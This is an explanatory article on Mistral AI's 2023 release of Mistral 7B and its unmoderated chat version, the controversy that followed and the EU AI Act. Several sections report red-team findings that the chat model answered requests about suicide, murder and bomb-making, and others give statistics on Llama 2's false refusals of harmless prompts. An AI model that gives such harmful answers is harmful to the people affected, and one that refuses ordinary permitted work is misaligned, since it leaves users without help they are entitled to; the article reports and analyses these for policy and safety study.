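# Mistral 7B's release without moderation safeguards and the controversy it caused

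## The model and how it was released

Mistral 7B is a small language model that Mistral AI, a Paris start-up, released for free in September 2023. Anyone could download it, run it on their own hardware, alter it and sell products built on it. At the same time, the company released a chat version, Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no moderation mechanism. Researchers and journalists soon showed that it would readily answer harmful requests, and critics asked why Mistral had published no safety tests. Mistral replied that safety is the job of those who build applications on a model. The dispute was about what a developer owes the public before releasing a model it cannot take back.

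### Parameters, weights and guardrails

A language model writes by predicting the next fragment of text, adding it, and predicting again. It calculates each prediction using numbers called parameters, or weights, which training adjusts until the predictions are good. The "7B" refers to the number of parameters (SiliconANGLE, *Mistral AI releases open-source language model with 7B parameters*, 2023), which Mistral AI's launch announcement, *Mistral 7B* (2023), gives as 7.3 billion. That was small even then, since the largest version of Llama 2, Meta's rival model, had 70 billion. Mistral 7B is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), the technical paper that followed in October, describes two changes to how the model processes earlier text, which make it faster and save memory.

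Most people in 2023 knew language models through services such as ChatGPT, where the company keeps the weights on its servers and users only send and receive text. The company can watch for misuse, close accounts and quickly replace the model with a corrected one. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer has none of this control over other people's copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of such models, lists the inability to recall them among the risks that current rules do not handle well.

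Developers train language models in stages. The first stage, by far the most expensive, trains the model to continue text from an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of information but is awkward to use. It may well respond to a question with five more questions, as an exam paper would. A shorter round of training on instructions paired with good answers, called fine-tuning, turns it into a chat model that replies to what the user asked. Safety training is a further round that trains the model to decline harmful requests.

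A base model has had no safety training, and nobody expects it to refuse anything. Mistral AI wrote in its *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1*, the notice on the download page, that Mistral 7B is a base model and "therefore" has no moderation mechanisms. That reasoning is sound for the base model, but it does not apply to the chat version, which Mistral AI chose to release without safety training.

Safety training is one kind of guardrail, which is any measure that limits what a model or an application will output. It builds the limit into the weights, so everyone who downloads them gets it. A guardrail can also be a standing instruction in the prompt, placed before the user's message, that tells the model to avoid harmful content. Whoever runs the model can add or delete this instruction with almost no effort. Or it can be a separate program, called a moderation classifier, that labels the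 model's inputs or outputs as acceptable or harmful. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a current example. An operator gives this small classifier a policy written as a yes-or-no question and the text or image to judge, and it returns a score.

Large developers now tend to combine several safeguards. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy of using them in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of one does less damage. The developer of an open-weight model controls only the training stage for copies that run on other people's machines. If it releases the weights without a guardrail, those copies have one only if an application developer, meaning a person or company that builds a product on the model, adds it.

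### The company and its promise to investors

Mistral AI was about five months old when it released the model. According to the company's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*, it began in April 2023, hired its first employee on 5 June and closed its seed round, the first large investment in a start-up, on 13 June. The round raised over €105 million, according to *Building With Mistral* (2023), the announcement by Lightspeed, the venture capital firm that led it.

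Investors funded Mistral because of its three founders. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, had worked at Google's DeepMind on Chinchilla and other well-known language-model projects. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta, where they had led the development of the first Llama models. The weights of those models leaked in early 2023, and Lightspeed credited the leak with setting off widespread enthusiasm for open models. Lample and Lacroix had therefore already seen what happens when a capable model spreads online outside its developer's control.

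Mistral had no product to show and made its case in a seven-page memo. Tim Smith and Amy Lewin published the memo on Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, on 21 June 2023, eight days after the funding round closed. Smith and Lewin (2023) reported in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral* that it had helped win over Lightspeed, the French billionaire Xavier Niel and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google.

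Their summary leaves out the passage on safety, so that passage rests on copies of the full text, and the copies look reliable. Every's *Mistral AI Memo Review*, a newsletter's annotated reading from the same month, credits Sifted with finding the document. The phrases that Smith and Lewin quote turn up in a re-hosted copy of Mistral AI's *mistral.ai strategic memo*, and the safety passage reads the same there as in a second copy, Alexander Jarvis' *Mistral.ai Strategic Memo*. (Jarvis's own introduction gets the year of the round and the lead investor wrong, but this does not affect the text below it.)

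Mistral told its investors that safety would be one of its "North stars". It promised to release models "in a well-staged way" and make sure that people could use them only "for purposes aligned with our values". It would give early access to a "red team", testers who try to make a model misbehave, and fix the problems they found.

How far this commits the company on Mistral 7B is debatable. The passage refers to "our models" without limiting which ones. A generous reader could still take it as a promise only about the planned models stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, because it appears next to those plans under the heading "Next stages", along with plans for a second funding round in 2024.

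A deeper problem is that two of the memo's promises conflict. A few pages earlier, Mistral had promised to publish models under a permissive open-source licence. Such a licence lets anyone use a model for any purpose, and no amount of staging or red-teaming can then restrict them to purposes the company approves of. Testing can find bad behaviour before release and training can reduce it, which is useful but much less than the memo offered.

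Mistral also argued that customers' ability to inspect a model is what makes it safe, a view that reappears in its public statements. It said businesses cannot check that a secret model's outputs are safe, and so cannot use one where safety is critical. Some companies keep their training data secret and then try to filter the model's output, but Mistral dismissed such filtering as "only a slim and breakable guarantee".

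### A magnet link, then an explanation

The first public sign of Mistral 7B was a post on Twitter that consisted of a string of letters and numbers. This was a magnet link, a pointer to a file on the BitTorrent network, and Mistral posted it on Tuesday 26 September 2023, by the account in 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot*. People began to pass the file around before they knew what it was. One of them put a copy on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the resulting page, Hugging Face's *mistral-7B-v0.1*, opens with the remark that Mistral had released the model "with no further information". The uploader guessed at the amount of training data, supposed that the model probably ran like Llama 2, and proposed that everyone work out the rest together. (That page gives the date as 27 September. Time zones would explain the difference.)

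Mistral explained the release on Wednesday 27 September in two posts on its website. It also opened a code repository on GitHub and a channel on the chat service Discord. The Next Web noted in *Paris-based Mistral releases first generative AI model* (2023) that the company offered no website where ordinary users could try the model. They had to download the 13.4-gigabyte torrent, or get the model through a service such as Hugging Face, and run it with their own software. Mensch told Smith (2023) the same day, in an interview for *The economics of trading equity for compute are not great*, that some of Mistral's later models would be open like this one and that customers would pay for others. Training had taken about 200,000 hours of processor time, whose cost Smith put at $400,000 to $450,000.

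Mistral released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence. According to The Next Web, the licence places no restrictions on use or reproduction beyond requiring attribution. Mistral advertised in its announcement that people could use the model "without restrictions".

A model released by torrent is very hard to withdraw. No central server hosts the file, so there is nobody to send a takedown request to. Instead, everyone who downloads the file can pass pieces of it on to others, which is called seeding. As 404 Media pointed out, the file stays available as long as one person keeps seeding it. Nobody can change the file either, including Mistral. The magnet link contains a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, which torrent programs use to find people who have a copy. A corrected file would have a different fingerprint, so it would be a second torrent alongside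 the first.

The torrent's name and size suggest that it held only the base model. Mistral distributed the chat version through Hugging Face, where a company can take down its own page. Doing so has limited effect, because the licence lets anyone republish the files, changed or unchanged, and Mistral cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. If the company had regretted the release a day later, it could have published a safer version and hoped that people would switch.

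### How Mistral made the chat version

Mistral AI made Mistral 7B Instruct to show that others could easily adapt the base model. It fine-tuned the base model on collections of instructions and answers that were already public on Hugging Face. "No tricks, no proprietary data", the company wrote in the announcement. Jiang and colleagues later called the result a "simple and preliminary demonstration".

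Neither the announcement nor the paper names the datasets. This matters for safety because a model learns to refuse requests from its training examples. If some of the answers in these public datasets were refusals, the model would have learned to refuse occasionally, in no particular pattern. Without the datasets' names, outsiders could find out what the model would refuse only by prompting it.

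Mistral also described the chat version, Mistral 7B Instruct, inconsistently. Its announcement presented the model as a quick exercise, which would excuse a good deal of roughness, but also said that it outperformed the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a finished product from one of the largest technology companies in the world. Readers who saw that comparison were bound to treat Mistral 7B Instruct as something to use.

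### What the launch posts covered

The announcement covered speed, benchmark scores and the licence. It now also includes a statement that the chat model "does not have any moderation mechanism". According to 404 Media, which compared the page with an archived copy, Mistral added this only after the safety researcher Paul Röttger had publicised some of the model's answers.

The second post, Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), argued for open models in general and touched on safety as a result of openness. It said that public institutions and companies would be able to audit open models for flaws, and that application developers could "customise the guardrails and the editorial tone". It called community work the surest way to "fight censorship and bias" and said the GitHub and Discord channels would help promote responsible use.

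Mistral reported no safety test, red-teaming exercise or safety training in either post. It had told its investors that it would give a red team early access, but it did not mention having done so. It did not devote a section to guardrails until the October paper, in which Jiang and colleagues recommended a guardrail prompt and suggested using the model itself to classify harmful content.

### Llama 2, the rival

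Mistral compared its model with Llama 2 throughout its announcement, which invited a comparison on safety as well. Meta had released Llama 2 ten weeks earlier, on 18 July 2023, also as an open-weight family. It had base and chat versions at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and was free for research and commercial use. Meta's launch post (2023) included a section on responsibility that covered its red-teaming and a guide for developers.

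To get Llama 2's weights on Hugging Face, people had to give Meta their contact details and accept a licence that bound them to a list of forbidden uses. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* rules out violence, terrorism and the exploitation of children, among other things. The policy cannot physically stop anyone who has the weights, but it gives Meta grounds to act against users who break it. Mistral 7B's Apache 2.0 licence contains no such restrictions.

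The larger difference was in the training. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta's annotators first wrote prompts they thought would draw an unsafe answer, then wrote the safe answer they wanted instead. The team trained the model on these pairs. After a few thousand pairs, annotators switched to comparing several answers from the model and picking the safest. The team trained a second model to predict their choices, and trained the chat model to produce answers that this second model scored highly.

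In the last step, called context distillation, the team put a guardrail prompt before difficult requests, collected the safer answers, and trained the model on them without the prompt. This built the guardrail into the model's weights. Context distillation sometimes made good answers vaguer, so the team kept the new answer only where it scored better than the old one.

More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, then tried to make the models give forbidden answers. Touvron and colleagues counted how many successful prompts each tester could write in an hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of attack and retraining. Meta had also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but held it back because there had not been enough time to red-team it.

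In an automatic test of toxic language, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model produced toxic text in 21 per cent of cases, and the chat model made from it in effectively none. Falcon and MPT instruction-following models of the same size, from two other developers, still scored about 8 and 16 per cent, so not every small chat model was free of toxic output when Mistral released its own. Meta made these measurements itself, and Touvron and colleagues concede that the content standards behind their separate human ratings probably favour Llama 2.

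Meta reported modest drawbacks from safety training. The team trained six variants with increasing amounts of safety data, up to about 100,000 examples alongside 900,000 ordinary ones. The average helpfulness score stayed level while the safety score rose. However, false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, also increased. They occurred on about one in 2,000 ordinary prompts. They were far more common on 210 prompts that the team had written to sound alarming, such as a request for the recipe of a sweet called "Christmas Crack".

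Meta applied all of this to the chat models. It also published the Llama 2 base models without safety training and advised developers to add their own protections before using them. In July 2023, anyone could therefore get a free model that had not been trained to refuse requests, provided they accepted Meta's terms and turned it into a chatbot themselves.

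## The critics' case for testing and disclosure before release

Within about two days of the launch, Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher at Bocconi University in Milan, had compiled a list of 178 prompts with the model's answers and posted about the results on Twitter. 404 Media ran its own tests and published an article that drew on both sets of results. Readers began arguing about the article on the evening of 29 September 2023, in the comments on *$260 Million AI Startup Releases 'Unmoderated' Chatbot Via Torrent* (2023), a post on the technology forum Slashdot.

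### What the testers found

According to 404 Media, the model would readily discuss the supposed benefits of ethnic cleansing and ways to restore racial segregation. It would also give instructions for suicide and for murdering a spouse, and explain how to get the materials for an illegal drug. The following week, Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reported that Mistral's model also answered a request about bomb-making that the chatbots of Meta, OpenAI and Google refused.

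Röttger seems to have tested the chat version of the model, judging by a paper that he and his colleagues published later that year, although 404 Media called it Mistral-7B-v0.1, which is the name of the base model. 404 Media's own results also look like those of a chat model, since one answer advised the user to see a therapist. The difference matters because harmful answers from a base model would not have been scandalous.

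The model refused some harmful requests but answered others. 404 Media got a seven-step reply when it asked about attacking a woman in the street, but a refusal when it asked about beating a wife. The model rejected the idea of keeping Jewish people out of universities, but gave detailed reasons when asked how ethnic cleansing had been beneficial in the Yugoslav Wars. Stray refusals in the training data could explain this inconsistency. Someone who tried two or three dangerous questions and got refusals might wrongly conclude that the model had safeguards.

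These tests showed what kinds of harmful answer the model would give, but not how often it gave them, because 404 Media reported no rate and chose its examples to make a point. Researchers later measured the rate and found it was high.

### When Mistral added its disclaimer

404 Media compared Mistral's release page with an archived copy and reported that the note about the missing moderation mechanism was added after Röttger's posts. It also reported that a similar line on Hugging Face was added later.

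Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) give the other account in a footnote to *XSTEST*, a paper on testing how chat models handle safe and unsafe prompts. They write that they sent Mistral's team the chat model's unsafe answers, and that Mistral added the note and created its guardrail prompt "shortly after".

The accounts are consistent. Mistral announced the model on 27 September. Röttger then posted about the model's answers and his team sent examples to Mistral, though it is unclear which came first. The note was up by the time 404 Media wrote about it, so probably by 29 September. Mistral published the guardrail prompt no later than its October paper.

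The two accounts are not independent, because Röttger was 404 Media's main source and the lead author of *XSTEST*. The archived page is the strongest evidence, since it does not rely on anyone's memory. An early version of Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1* supports the same conclusion, because it covers the training data, prompt format and architecture but lacks the "Limitations" section in which the note later appeared.

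Neither account proves that Mistral acted because of Röttger, although the timing makes it likely. Outsiders certainly helped with the guardrail prompt, since Mistral AI thanks "the community" on its documentation page *Safe Prompt* for the adversarial prompts it used as a test. There were 175 unsafe prompts, according to the October paper, which is close enough to 178 to suggest that many of them were Röttger's, but Mistral does not name the source.

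Röttger and colleagues summarise the note as a statement that the model was "intentionally unmoderated". This goes slightly beyond the note, in which Mistral did not say whether the omission was intentional. On 4 October, however, Mensch said at a conference run by Sifted that leaving out moderation "was not a mistake".

Mistral AI still dates the release page 27 September 2023 and doesn't indicate that it added the statement about the missing moderation mechanism later. Maruccia's *OpenAI competitor Mistral brings open-source language models back to the forefront* treated that statement as part of the official announcement. A reader who did the same would wrongly think the statement was already there when Röttger complained about its absence.

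### What Röttger asked for

The argument soon turned to censorship. 404 Media read the bare magnet link as an ideological statement, and supporters of "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible, praised the release. On Slashdot, one commenter was tired of AI ethicists acting as gatekeepers of knowledge. Another was sure Röttger would have objected to an unmoderated model under any circumstances.

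Röttger's actual complaint, emailed to 404 Media, was narrower. His "biggest issue" was that Mistral had published no safety evaluation and had not even mentioned safety. He wrote that if the company meant to release an unmoderated model, it should have said so from the start. He thought a well-funded organisation whose model many people would use had "a responsibility to be open about safety, or lack thereof", especially when presenting the model as an alternative to Llama 2.

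The words "or lack thereof" would allow a company to release a model without safeguards, as long as it tells people. Röttger is also an unlikely advocate of refusal, since the main purpose of *XSTEST* is to detect false refusals, and an earlier draft criticised Llama 2 for them. According to Röttger and colleagues, Meta dropped the model's standard guardrail prompt in response to this and other criticism.

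Critics complained that Mistral had published no safety evaluation and had not said at first that the chat model was unmoderated. They argued that a developer with its money and reach owed the public both the evaluation and the disclosure.

The best argument for a duty to test and disclose before release is that only Mistral could do it, because nobody else had the model yet. Application developers need to know how a chat model responds to dangerous requests so they can decide which guardrails to add. If the model's developer publishes test results, everyone can use them; otherwise each application developer has to repeat the work or guess.

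The timing of tests also matters, because Mistral could not correct copies that people had already downloaded. Only a test before release could have led it to retrain the model first or withhold it, as Meta had withheld the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2.

A basic test would also have taken little work. Röttger got through 178 prompts in a couple of days, a small job for a company that had just raised €105 million. A test that short can't replace months of red-teaming, but it showed that the chat model would help with suicide and murder.

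Testing a model and publishing the results does not make it less helpful, so the usual objection to safety measures has little force here. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 342*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, noted that Mistral had made no apparent attempt to shape its models for safety. Clark also passed on anecdotal reports that this made them more helpful than Llama 2, and observed that safety measures can therefore seem to make models less useful. That is a reason to be careful with safety training.

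Disclosure is useful even to people who want a model that never refuses. One Slashdot commenter gave the example of checking social media posts against a site's rules. A model that refuses to process hateful text can't do this, because the job requires examining such text. Someone building a homework helper for children would want a model that does refuse it, and both need to know which kind they are downloading.

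Disclosure does much less to prevent deliberate misuse. A notice that the model is unmoderated will not deter someone looking for help with a crime, who may even find the notice convenient. Röttger's proposal mainly protects application developers and the people who use their products. Critics who wanted to stop malicious users had to argue for stronger measures, such as safety training or withholding the weights.

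404 Media hinted at a broader standard by comparing the model with a search engine. It accepted that language models repeat information already on the internet, but pointed out that Google answers a question about killing one's wife with a link to a domestic violence hotline. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Google runs a finished service and decides what its users see, so its closest counterpart is a company that builds a chatbot on Mistral 7B. Mensch made roughly this argument in defense of the release.

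### Whether the note was enough

Mistral's note was plainly worded, appeared within days, and dealt with most of the complaint about labelling. The delay still mattered, because other people had begun to repackage the model almost immediately. By 28 September, TheBloke was offering compressed versions of the chat model on Hugging Face as *Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 GPTQ*. Anyone who downloaded a copy before the correction would learn about the change only by going back to the page.

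Mistral did not label its model as uncensored, and advertised it as better than a Llama 2 chat model that Meta had trained to refuse some requests. Experienced users may have known without being told that Mistral's model lacked safeguards. One Slashdot commenter asked why the release was news at all, since Hugging Face was "jam-packed full" of uncensored models, but the model this commenter was using had "Uncensored" in its name.

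Mistral said in the note that it had added no moderation mechanism, but it did not describe how the model behaves, so it left the complaint about evaluation unanswered. This omission matters because 404 Media's results were uneven, and nobody could have predicted from the note which dangerous questions the model would refuse.

Mistral AI's October paper reported that the chat model declined all 175 unsafe prompts when the guardrail prompt was in place. It gave no figure for the model without that prompt, which is how the model runs by default. Mistral did have the answers. In *On-demand answers available?*, a request on Hugging Face to see them, the user Quetzalcoatl-homotopy quoted a passage from Mistral's documentation that had once offered them "on demand" because they contained text that readers might find unsafe or upsetting. That is a fair reason for not publishing the answers, but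 Mistral could still have published the number of refusals. Meta had reported how often its Llama 2 base models produced toxic text, even though those models had no safety training either.

Röttger overstated Mistral AI's silence on safety. At launch, the company called open models "precious safeguards against the misuse of generative AI", though it was referring to open models in general, not Mistral 7B.

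Mistral's best reply to the claim that it had failed in a duty is its argument that outsiders can audit open models. That process worked up to a point, since Röttger, an outside researcher, found flaws within two days and the company responded with a note and a guardrail prompt. But the audit only required typing prompts and reading the answers, which people can do just as well with a closed model, so it depended little on the open weights. It also came too late to affect the files people had already downloaded, and it happened only because Röttger chose to spend time on it.

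Röttger's two conditions, funding and reach, sensibly distinguish Mistral from a student who uploads a modified model to Hugging Face, whom nobody expects to run a safety evaluation first. Funding makes the test affordable, and wider reach means more people are harmed if nobody runs it. Mistral could also argue that the chat version was a quick demonstration by a very young company, but both conditions would still apply. Mensch places responsibility on whoever builds the application, but the test is still needed because those builders would use the results.

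### Risk assessment before open release

Policymakers have since taken up the idea that developers should assess a model before releasing its weights. In December 2023, negotiators reached a political deal on the European Union's AI Act, and Mistral released the weights of a stronger model two days later. Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) used that release to illustrate what the Act lacked, including mandatory basic safety standards.

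Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, go further than Röttger did. They argue in *Beyond the Binary* that developers should release a model's weights only with credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. Government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity would first identify specific threats and set thresholds. Developers would test each model against these before deciding how to release it.

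Most models could still be free for anyone to download. If a model exceeded a threshold but was valuable to science, the developer might give the weights only to vetted researchers, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict access to their records. Researchers could also work with a model in a sandbox, without getting a copy of its weights. The three authors accept that some future models may be too dangerous even for these arrangements, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

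The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is closer to Röttger's request. It is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, and Mistral has reportedly committed to it. Because developers of open-weight models can do little to monitor misuse after release, the code encourages them to focus on building in safeguards beforehand, documenting their models clearly and telling downstream users about the risks.

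Özcan and colleagues surveyed developers' practices in mid-2025 and found them uneven. OpenAI had promised to test a planned open-weight model against its own framework for severe risks, and then delayed the release on safety grounds. Meta had released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own framework. Without a common standard, one company could release a model that another would have considered too dangerous.

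These proposals mostly address severe harms from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Mistral 7B would very probably have passed the tests, and Özcan and colleagues expect that many existing models would be low-risk. Röttger's demand would still have applied to it, because a model far too weak to help with a biological weapon can give a suicidal teenager instructions. Mistral has since accepted a duty to test for at least one everyday harm. Its commitments on child sexual abuse material include releasing generative models only after training and evaluating them for child safety.

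## Mistral's case that guardrails belong to application developers

Arthur Mensch answered the critics on 4 October 2023 at the Sifted Summit, a conference for start-ups. He described Mistral's models as "middleware", meaning software that other programs rely on, and "almost as a programming language". People use programming languages to write malware as well as useful software. According to Sifted, Mensch concluded that "the responsibility for the safe distribution of AI systems lies with the application maker".

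He also said the best way to make an AI product safe was to build a model that can answer any prompt and then instruct it about what it may and may not answer. On this view, a chat model that refuses nothing is an unfinished component for the application developer to complete.

Mensch conceded that companies like Mistral should be responsible for giving developers the tools to put guardrails on models. Mistral had not met that responsibility at launch. By Mensch's account, developers were already building products such as company chatbots on Mistral 7B, but Mistral published its guardrail prompt only after the release and its separate moderation tools much later.

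### Why leave the limits out?

Applications differ in what they should refuse. A drug reference for hospital staff has to discuss lethal doses, and a tool for crime novelists has to describe murders, but a bank's customer-service chatbot has no reason to do either. Mistral could not know which applications developers would build. In its launch post, the company argued that developers who have the weights can set their own limits "instead of depending on the choices and biases of black-box model providers". Mensch similarly told French Tech Journal that Mistral gave its technology away so that application makers could run it wherever they wanted and modify it as they saw fit.

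Mistral also objected to letting a few companies set limits for everyone. A company that offers a model only through its own servers controls everything the model writes, which Mistral called a "cultural liability". 404 Media, though critical of the release, gave examples of such control going wrong: ChatGPT would not engage in harmless sexting, and Microsoft's Bing refused to generate an image of Julius Caesar. The argument also had commercial value, since Mensch expected many European customers to be unwilling to rely on American providers.

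These are good reasons to let developers change a model's limits, but they don't show that the model should start with none. Mistral could have published two chat versions, one trained to refuse harmful requests and one not, and let developers choose. Mistral might answer that the refusing version would still reflect Mistral's judgement of what is harmful and that many developers would keep it out of habit, but developers also keep models without limits out of habit.

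The argument about audits is stronger than Röttger's quick test suggested. Besides typing in a few questions, someone with the weights can run millions of prompts without the company's permission, study the calculations inside the model, and keep an unchanged copy so that others can repeat the test. A company that hosts its own model can close a researcher's account or replace the model halfway through a study.

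However, the weights do not show what data the model was trained on, and Mistral did not name the datasets behind its chat version. Mensch later said that European law should not force him to disclose business secrets, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. An auditor could therefore find a flaw in Mistral 7B but might not be able to trace it to the data that caused it.

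### A use that refusals can hinder

Some charities reply to hateful posts online with counter-narratives, which are messages that challenge the posts. Writing these by hand is slow and distressing, so researchers have tried to have models write them. As in content moderation, the model has to process slurs and threats.

In *Think Like a Person Before Responding*, Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2025) tested how well three current models do this, one each from OpenAI, Meta and the Canadian company Cohere. They gave the models about 5,000 examples of hate speech from an existing research collection and 2,000 tweets from a dataset on hatred of women and immigrants. They asked for replies in three ways: plainly, with an instruction to write as a charity worker, and with a further instruction to be compassionate.

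Refusals were rare. Only Cohere's model refused, and only on the tweets. It refused 0.9 per cent of the time with the plain request and 0.1 per cent or less with the others. Slurs in the tweets seemed to trigger the refusals. They also sometimes led the model to reply as if it were the victim. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they may have missed evasive answers.

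This supports Mistral's argument only weakly, because by 2025 the problem was small in models from large developers. It was probably worse in 2023, when Llama 2 was known for false refusals. Ngueajio and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from an earlier study, in which Llama 2 and Mistral models frequently produced toxic text when researchers tested them on the same collection of hate speech. A charity that wants to calm an argument has as much reason to worry about a hateful reply as about a refusal.

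They also used version 0.2 of Mistral's chat model, Mistral 7B Instruct, to label the emotions in the replies, another task that involves reading unpleasant text.

### Support from accelerationists and open-source advocates

Supporters of effective accelerationism called the release "based", internet slang for admirably bold, and they dismiss people who want to slow AI down as "decels". Open-source advocates offered more of an argument. According to 404 Media's summary, they say that if everyone has access, people can adapt AI to their actual needs, the technology improves faster, and outsiders can see how it works.

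Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made a fuller version of this argument before Mistral had released anything. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will be used harmlessly. He reasoned that the only way to prevent misuse of a powerful model is therefore to stop people from using it directly and offer them a restricted service instead. The few companies with full access would then gain dangerous power over everyone else. Howard concluded that governments should regulate the use of models rather than their development, and hold those who cause harm liable.

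Howard was arguing against government licences for developing the most powerful models, and much of his argument does not apply to Mistral 7B. A company can give a model safety training and still release its weights, as Meta did with Llama 2's chat models, which it had trained to refuse harmful requests.

Howard also approved of disclosure rules that give people the information they need to use models properly, which is close to Röttger's request. One can believe both that application developers are responsible for safety and that Mistral should have told them how its chat model behaved.

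### The fight over the EU AI Act

The same argument soon entered European politics. In June 2023, the European Parliament had proposed that the AI Act, then still a draft, put obligations on the developers of general-purpose models. Mensch objected in a statement that Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced on 16 November. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage", Mensch wrote. He argued that governments do not regulate the programming language C just because someone could write malware in it, but instead ban the malware and strengthen networks.

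Two days later France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that took a similar line. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted a code of conduct instead of rules in the Act for foundation models (another name for general-purpose models). Application providers would face stricter rules if their products were high-risk. Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that this would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model underneath it.

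Parliament's negotiators resisted. Axel Voss, a German member, said that even minimum standards for self-regulation would need to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information, which was what Parliament was asking for. Outside groups also objected. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) called it a "gross mistake" to leave the building blocks of AI without binding rules. *Protect the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, rejected the claim that regulators never intervene below the level of the finished product, pointing out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access.

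Mensch's choice of an engine as a comparison was unfortunate, because the EU requires makers of engines for diggers and other off-road machines to meet emission limits before anyone installs the engines. A model that gives instructions for suicide will also give them in every application whose developer does not add a guardrail. This weakens the defence that Mensch's supporters could offer, that an engine pollutes in any machine whereas the harm from a model depends on what people do with it.

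Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been France's digital minister until 2022, led the company's lobbying. He told an interviewer in October 2023 that the Act "could kill Mistral", depending on its final form, VentureBeat reported. As a minister he had called for more regulation, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The group also found that Mistral, with just 22 employees, had access to the highest levels of government. Corporate Europe Observatory is openly hostile to such lobbying, and its findings are a reason to examine Mistral's argument closely. They do not refute it, since Howard had made much the same argument before Mistral had a model to protect.

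Mensch made the point again in a December interview, where he called a language model "just a mathematical tool", neutral in itself, and said people were confusing models with applications. *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)* (Midha, Mensch and Ermon, 2024) later republished the interview for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in Mistral.

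Mensch lost on the principle, because the final Act does regulate models, but in practice he got much of what he wanted. Verfassungsblog complained that the minimum rules for models amounted to transparency and limited copyright provisions, and open-source models received broad exemptions. Mensch told the newspaper *Le Monde* that the result was "perfectly manageable". *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in March 2025 he still thought it workable, though premature and too focused on technology.

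### Who has which duties in late 2026

The Act now puts some duties on model developers and others on the companies that build or use applications. The table takes its legal text from the European Commission's *Article 53*, its dates from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), and its account of the different roles from Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026). High-risk applications include software that sorts job applications or scores exams.

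| Who | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Document training, testing and evaluation results; tell application developers about capabilities and limitations; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Developer of a general-purpose model with an open-source licence and public weights | Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content; full duties if the model poses systemic risk | Same dates |
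| Developer of a high-risk application | Manage risks, document the system, allow for human oversight and show that it meets the requirements | From December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
| Organisation that uses a high-risk application | Oversee and monitor it, and keep its logs | Same dates as for high-risk developers |
| Developer of an ordinary chatbot | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Since August 2026 |

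Article 53 contains no duty to train a model to refuse harmful requests. A company that released a general-purpose model today on Mistral 7B's terms would also escape the two duties closest to Röttger's demand, which are to document evaluation results and to inform application developers about limitations. It would still have to summarise its training content, something Mistral did not do in 2023. (Stricter rules cover models that pose systemic risk, which depends largely on the computing power used to train them.)

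Some outputs are prohibited regardless of the model. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine practices that the law bans, including the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. The newest ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate content, took effect this month.

Outside these bans, the Act may not require anyone to stop an ordinary chatbot from giving a user instructions for suicide. The model's developer has no duty under the Act to train it to refuse, and the chatbot's developer has no general duty to add a guardrail. Other laws, such as those on product liability, may still apply. But Mensch's argument depends on application developers being responsible, and for everyday chatbots the Act requires little of them beyond disclosing the use of AI.

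For high-risk uses, the Act is closer to Mensch's position. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for sorting job applications takes on a provider's full duties. The model's developer must still help that company, under a written agreement that specifies the information and technical access it needs. Lawmakers exempted the makers of free open-source components from this requirement but deliberately kept general-purpose models within it. It is unclear how such an agreement would work when a company has downloaded a model without contacting its developer.

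Mensch had asked for rules on applications rather than models, but so far Europe has done roughly the reverse. In 2026 lawmakers postponed the rules on high-risk applications, partly because the technical standards were late, but left the rules on general-purpose models unchanged. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office has also opened a channel for application developers to report problems, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

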